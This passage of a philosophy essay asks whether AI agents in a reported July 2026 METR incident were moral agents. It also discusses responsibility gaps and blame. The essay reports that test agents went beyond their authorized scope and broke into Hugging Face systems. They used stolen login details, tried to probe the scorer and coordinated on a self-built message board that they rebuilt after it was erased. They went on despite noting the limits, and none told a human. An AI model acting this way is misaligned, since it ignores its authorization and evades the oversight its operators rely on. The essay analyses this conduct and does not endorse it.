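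METR says the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. To find out why agents had joined, it had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that did so around the busiest hour, and note every reason that appeared:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
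| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. METR didn't have time to check them in detail, and its AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

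Calling the agents "motivated" can be a claim about their behaviour, that it depended on what they expected to gain. Good evidence supports this. Their false belief about the scorer explains why they went to so much trouble when they already had the flags, just as a cat's false belief that there is a mouse inside explains why it crouches at an empty mousehole. Another agent had set up a device to report on the scorer, at some risk to its own result. Just before submitting its work, it estimated that a bolder version of the plan had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping, put the risk at perhaps more than 20 per cent, and removed the device.

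The experiment on rats and pellets suggests a better test. We could tell half the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, and see whether only the other half kept trying to fool the scorer. The closest case in METR's evidence is the agent that sent out hundreds of assignments. It hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs. When the agents it sent to look found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

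"Motivated" can also suggest that the agents wanted something in the way a person does, with some feeling about whether they got it. METR's evidence can't establish that. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and METR describes the agents as expressing great excitement. But they learned to write from human texts, in which people who make a discovery often write like this, so we would expect the same words whether or not the agents felt anything. The same goes for "altruism". Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others, but this doesn't show whether they felt the concern that Rowlands attributes to the dog on the motorway.

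An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what actually influenced its behaviour. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions for two models. When the models used a hint, one mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average and the other 39 per cent. So we shouldn't assume that every line in the transcripts gives an agent's real reasons. But when hundreds of agents write that they want to learn about the scorer and then spend days trying to, their reasoning probably has some connection to what they do.

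The agents also adapted to what happened. Their machines sometimes restarted unexpectedly, which interested them because a restart might have wiped parts of their transcripts. One agent tried to cause a restart on purpose and never came back, and the others warned one another not to repeat its experiment. They then suspected that memory errors caused the restarts, but this theory lost support after several agents reported restarts without any strain on memory. These systems pass the test of agency that the thermostat failed, because they changed what they did when their actions turned out to have different effects. Someone who counts everything an agent has read as part of its state could still say that its rule never changed, but they could say the same of MENACE.

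The agents could also represent the limits on their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks and found them often. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the job.

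Writing down a limit is not the same as being guided by it, and METR found that ethical worries only rarely changed what the agents did. But there were exceptions:

- One agent described the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.
- One found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, because of the ethical risk, though it went on using stolen login details.
- One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact that would probably amount to manipulating a real person. The first agent dropped the idea.

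No agent told a human what was going on. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One noticed exposed login details and reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

### Whether this is genuine agency

In April 2025, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argued in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency, even of the basic kind they attribute to a bacterium. The events of July 2026 are a good test of their reasons, some of which have held up much better than others.

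One of their reasons is that AI systems work strictly within objectives that people have programmed. The agents in July had a narrow objective, to exploit one program through one flaw, and they went far beyond it. One wrote that its task included no instruction to help other agents. Their wish to pass the test did come from OpenAI, which had set the test, and a researcher told METR that their training had sometimes required them to collaborate. But this shows only that their goals came from outside them, as Ernie's did, and Ernie still acted.

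Formosa and colleagues also say that systems such as ChatGPT only react to prompts, can't learn from experience as it happens, and can't shape how they engage with the world. This is hard to reconcile with what the agents did on their message board. Nobody prompted them to build it. When its top level became crowded, two agents separately thought of setting up mailboxes. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, others soon started signing their messages so that readers could check who wrote them. An agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. These were new ways of engaging with their surroundings, and some spread because they worked.

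Formosa and colleagues make a stronger point about the body. They draw on the *enactive* view, which holds that a mind grows out of a living body's interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium falls apart if it can't find food, but nothing in an AI agent falls apart if it fails a hacking test, and in July several agents risked ending their own runs for the sake of the others. If agency requires a norm of self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues argue, these AI systems lack agency. But the case for that requirement isn't strong. Some *E. coli* cells burst to kill their relatives' competitors, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is clearly acting, even though he isn't preserving himself.

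Formosa and colleagues say that *autonomous* agency, a more demanding kind, requires the ability to reflect on one's values and revise them. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes the systems' values and leaves them unable to criticise those values. METR's evidence doesn't refute this. The agents sometimes asked whether an act was ethical, but METR gives no example of one asking whether passing the test mattered enough to justify what it was doing, a question that might have occurred to a person breaking into a stranger's computers to pass an exam.

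So it seems that the agents acted, and acted flexibly, but were much worse at questioning their goals than at finding ways to achieve them.

### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009) set out what many philosophers still regard as the standard view, that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. A man lacks the first ability if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, and a person with severe psychosis may lack the second. Himma thinks that both abilities presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

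Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks us to imagine philosophers and engineers building a robot. They can give it any ability they like, but it will never have conscious experiences. It could register damage to its arm and pull the arm away, but it would feel no pain. Semler argues that this robot could still have four abilities that moral agency requires.

The first is action. Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and people often have these without any accompanying feeling. A woman packing her passport for Zurich uses her belief that Switzerland is a country, without the belief feeling like anything. She may also want a pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling the desire. This is convincing for everyday cases, though someone might reply that wanting the pen counts as a desire only because it serves other desires that she does feel, and Semler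 admits that ultimate desires are harder. But on the most popular theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and the agents in July had something that did this.

Another is having moral concepts. A robot could not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain changes what people do. Semler argues that we use this same outside knowledge when we think about someone else's pain. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind person with a device that detects colours can't fully grasp "red". Semler answers that the blind person would still have the concept of red, and could learn that red makes people think of anger. Nobody grasps any concept completely, so the question is how much of a grasp a moral agent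 needs. The agent that vetoed the email seems to have had a usable concept of manipulation. The instructions METR describes covered which flaw to use, not how to treat researchers, so the agent was apparently applying a more general idea to a new case.

Semler divides *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and adjust one's conduct to them, into three parts. Suppose a man's short way home would injure a bystander and a longer way would injure nobody. To be responsive to reasons, he has to notice that the short way would injure someone, count that as a reason against it, and be able to take the long way because of it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a being without feelings could not "feel the pull" of such a reason. But people sometimes do the right thing while feeling pulled entirely the other way, and Semler points out that we wouldn't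 call someone unresponsive to reasons just because feelings played no part in her decisions.

The agents did worst on the last of these three parts. They often noticed that the attack was out of scope, and sometimes treated this as a reason against it, but they rarely stopped. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that a responsible person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern but need only react to some of them. They think someone who can react to one good reason could have reacted to others, so a thief who would have stayed at home to avoid a large enough fine could also have stayed at home for his victim's sake. If they are right, the few agents that held back are important evidence that the others could have done so too. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single research model, so whatever made it possible for one copy to refuse was probably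 present in the rest. But this inference isn't certain, because a smoker who would put out her cigarette if the building caught fire may still be unable to stop for the sake of her health.

The remaining ability is moral understanding, grasping why something is wrong and not just that it is. Semler borrows a list of tests from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about a similar case. The list includes no test of feelings. Semler also notes that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

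Véliz has a good reply to this example. We know what pain is like, even though we don't know what it is like to be an octopus, and perhaps some acquaintance with pain lets us understand why any of it matters. Semler answers that defenders of this view must explain what the acquaintance adds. She concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but says she has at least shifted the burden of proof.

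That seems fair, but the burden may be easy to meet. A robot could learn that pain is bad the way a tourist learns that pointing with one's foot is rude. The tourist can follow the rule, explain it and extend it to new cases without seeing why the gesture is so bad. Someone who has burned her hand knows from experience what is bad about burning. The real disagreement between Himma and Semler is whether a moral agent needs that kind of insight or only the tourist's understanding. The tourist can still do wrong by pointing with his foot, so the insight seems less important for judging conduct than for deciding how much blame someone deserves.

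METR couldn't give Hills's tests to the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. If the model was not conscious, deactivating it probably wronged nobody. Formosa and colleagues argue that a moral patient must be able to consciously register that something has helped or frustrated its interests. They therefore suggest that a machine could be a limited kind of moral agent without being a moral patient, as the quarry company may be.

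### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody is responsible. We can hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning has limited knowledge of what it will do and limited control over it. Matthias thought we would have to either live with this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

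In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately, and for its own reasons, bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. He argues that we can't fairly blame the programmers, who may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, or the commanding officer, who did not choose this one. Nor can we hold the aircraft responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody should send such machines to war. He compares them to child soldiers, who have enough independence to weaken their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do.

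The usual reply is that developers and users can be at fault without foreseeing the particular harm. If a dog has already bitten two people, its owner can be at fault for the next bite without having predicted who the victim would be. OpenAI was in much the same position. METR reports that an agent gained control of an internal system on 26 June, and that agents were already leaving one another messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI started an investigation. It paused some tests, repaired the weakness it had found, and erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

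OpenAI had also switched off some of its protections, because it could learn little from a test of hacking skill if a filter blocked every attempt. But METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. In Hart's terms, OpenAI had both the capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. There is no large responsibility gap here, although outsiders can't easily tell how the fault is divided between the company and particular people in it.

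OpenAI's fault was carelessness, which may not account for the whole wrong. It did not decide to break into Hugging Face, and if the agents did, no one answers for that decision. John Danaher calls a related problem the *retribution gap* (2016), because people who have suffered a wrong want to punish whoever did it, and a robot is a poor target. Wanting to punish someone may not be a reason to look for a culprit, since people also want this after an earthquake. But an earthquake does not consider whether it is going too far, so the comparison is less convincing here.

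If a careful developer's system did something that nobody had reason to expect, the developer would not be to blame, but it could still have to pay. English owners forfeited carts as deodands whether or not they had been careless, and a modern rule of strict liability can make a company compensate its victims without accusing it of anything. Such a rule fills the gap in compensation but does not fill any gap in blame.

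Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or point to somebody else's fault.

If Hugging Face sued under this law, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that the agents did it on their own. It could make the similar argument that no reasonable company would have expected them to, but it would then have to explain the message board it had erased a few days before. The law also leaves open whether the agents acted. An employer often has to pay when her driver speeds on a delivery, even though the driver is the one who chose to speed.

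### How people blame machines

Many people are willing to judge a machine morally. In 2019, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz published three studies about a military dilemma. A drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, which may kill a child, or call off the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants asked about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with 51 per cent of those asked about the autonomous drone. Those who judged the machines held them to much the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said the missile should be launched.

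The obvious explanation is that people blame a machine when they think it has a mind of some kind. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). Their 347 participants read about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and the system's abilities varied between groups. People blamed the system more if they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more willing to say it knew if it seemed more sophisticated. The results also suggested that people shifted blame from the user to the system when the system was more sophisticated. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo similarly reported that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more for wrongdoing.

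People who want to punish a machine may not think that doing so would achieve anything. In two studies with 3,559 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2021 that people wanted to punish automated agents for harm but did not believe that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved.

If blame does move from people to machines in this way, how we describe the events of July matters. A reader who learns that the agents were "excited", "altruistic" and "motivated" may think less about who switched off the filters. That would be a mistake even if all those words were accurate, because holding the agents responsible does not make people any less responsible.

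### Four judgements on the agents

The easiest judgement is that the outcome was bad. The agents got into private records and code, and Hugging Face had to find out what they had done and lock them out. A faulty update that exposed the same records would have been bad for the same reasons, so this judgement doesn't require that an agent caused the outcome.

The agents' conduct also broke a norm, since they had instructions to use one flaw in one program. It is harder to say whether they did something morally wrong or only departed from their instructions, as the thermostat does when someone wires the heater backwards. On the argument from guidance, their conduct can be wrong only if a moral standard, or the considerations behind it, could have guided the agents. The agents that held back are evidence that this was possible. Some gave the effect on other people as their reason, and one changed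 its plan because another agent objected.

A sceptic could say that the agents were responding to words such as "malicious", much as an engineered bacterium might respond to a chemical that patients release when in pain. This is possible, and researchers could test it by describing the same break-in without such words, or by using the words about something harmless. If the agents held back only when the words appeared, the sceptic would be right. The veto on the email is slight evidence against this, because an email politely asking for access doesn't look like an attack. Until someone runs these tests, it seems reasonable to say that the agents probably did wrong, though with less confidence than we would have about a person.

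The evidence that the agents had a bad disposition is stronger than the evidence for any single wrongful act, because so many of them behaved the same way. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began and were active during it, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later traced the behaviour behind the break-in to May. The agents shared a tendency to weigh a known limit against the chance of passing and give it very little weight, rather than any malice. They did this especially when the task was impossible and others were already breaking the limit. Many people would behave badly under the same pressures, so we shouldn't assume that the models would do this everywhere. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

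The agents' tendency to notice that something was unethical and carry on is much closer to what we call a vice in people than to the bluntness that makes a knife bad, because a knife doesn't consider whether it ought to cut. The tendency belongs to the model more than to any one agent, since each agent was a single run that lasted a few days at most, and hundreds of them showed it.

The case for blaming the agents is the weakest. As with the quarry company, there is no point in wanting the agents to suffer unless they can, and nobody has shown that they can. If blame means demanding that a wrongdoer acknowledge what it did and change, it is unclear which agent could meet the demand. The runs are over, and the next copy of the model would know nothing about July unless somebody told it. Even then, it could apologise only for what another copy did. Retraining the model may improve it, but that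 is closer to preventing further harm than to asking a wrongdoer to answer for its actions.

A demand might have worked while the agents were still running. The agent that wanted to send the email gave up its plan when another agent told it why it shouldn't, which a dog or a swarm could not have done. In July the only complaints METR described came from other agents, but we may also be able to reason with an agent of this kind during a run, and to complain that it is doing wrong in the hope that it will stop.
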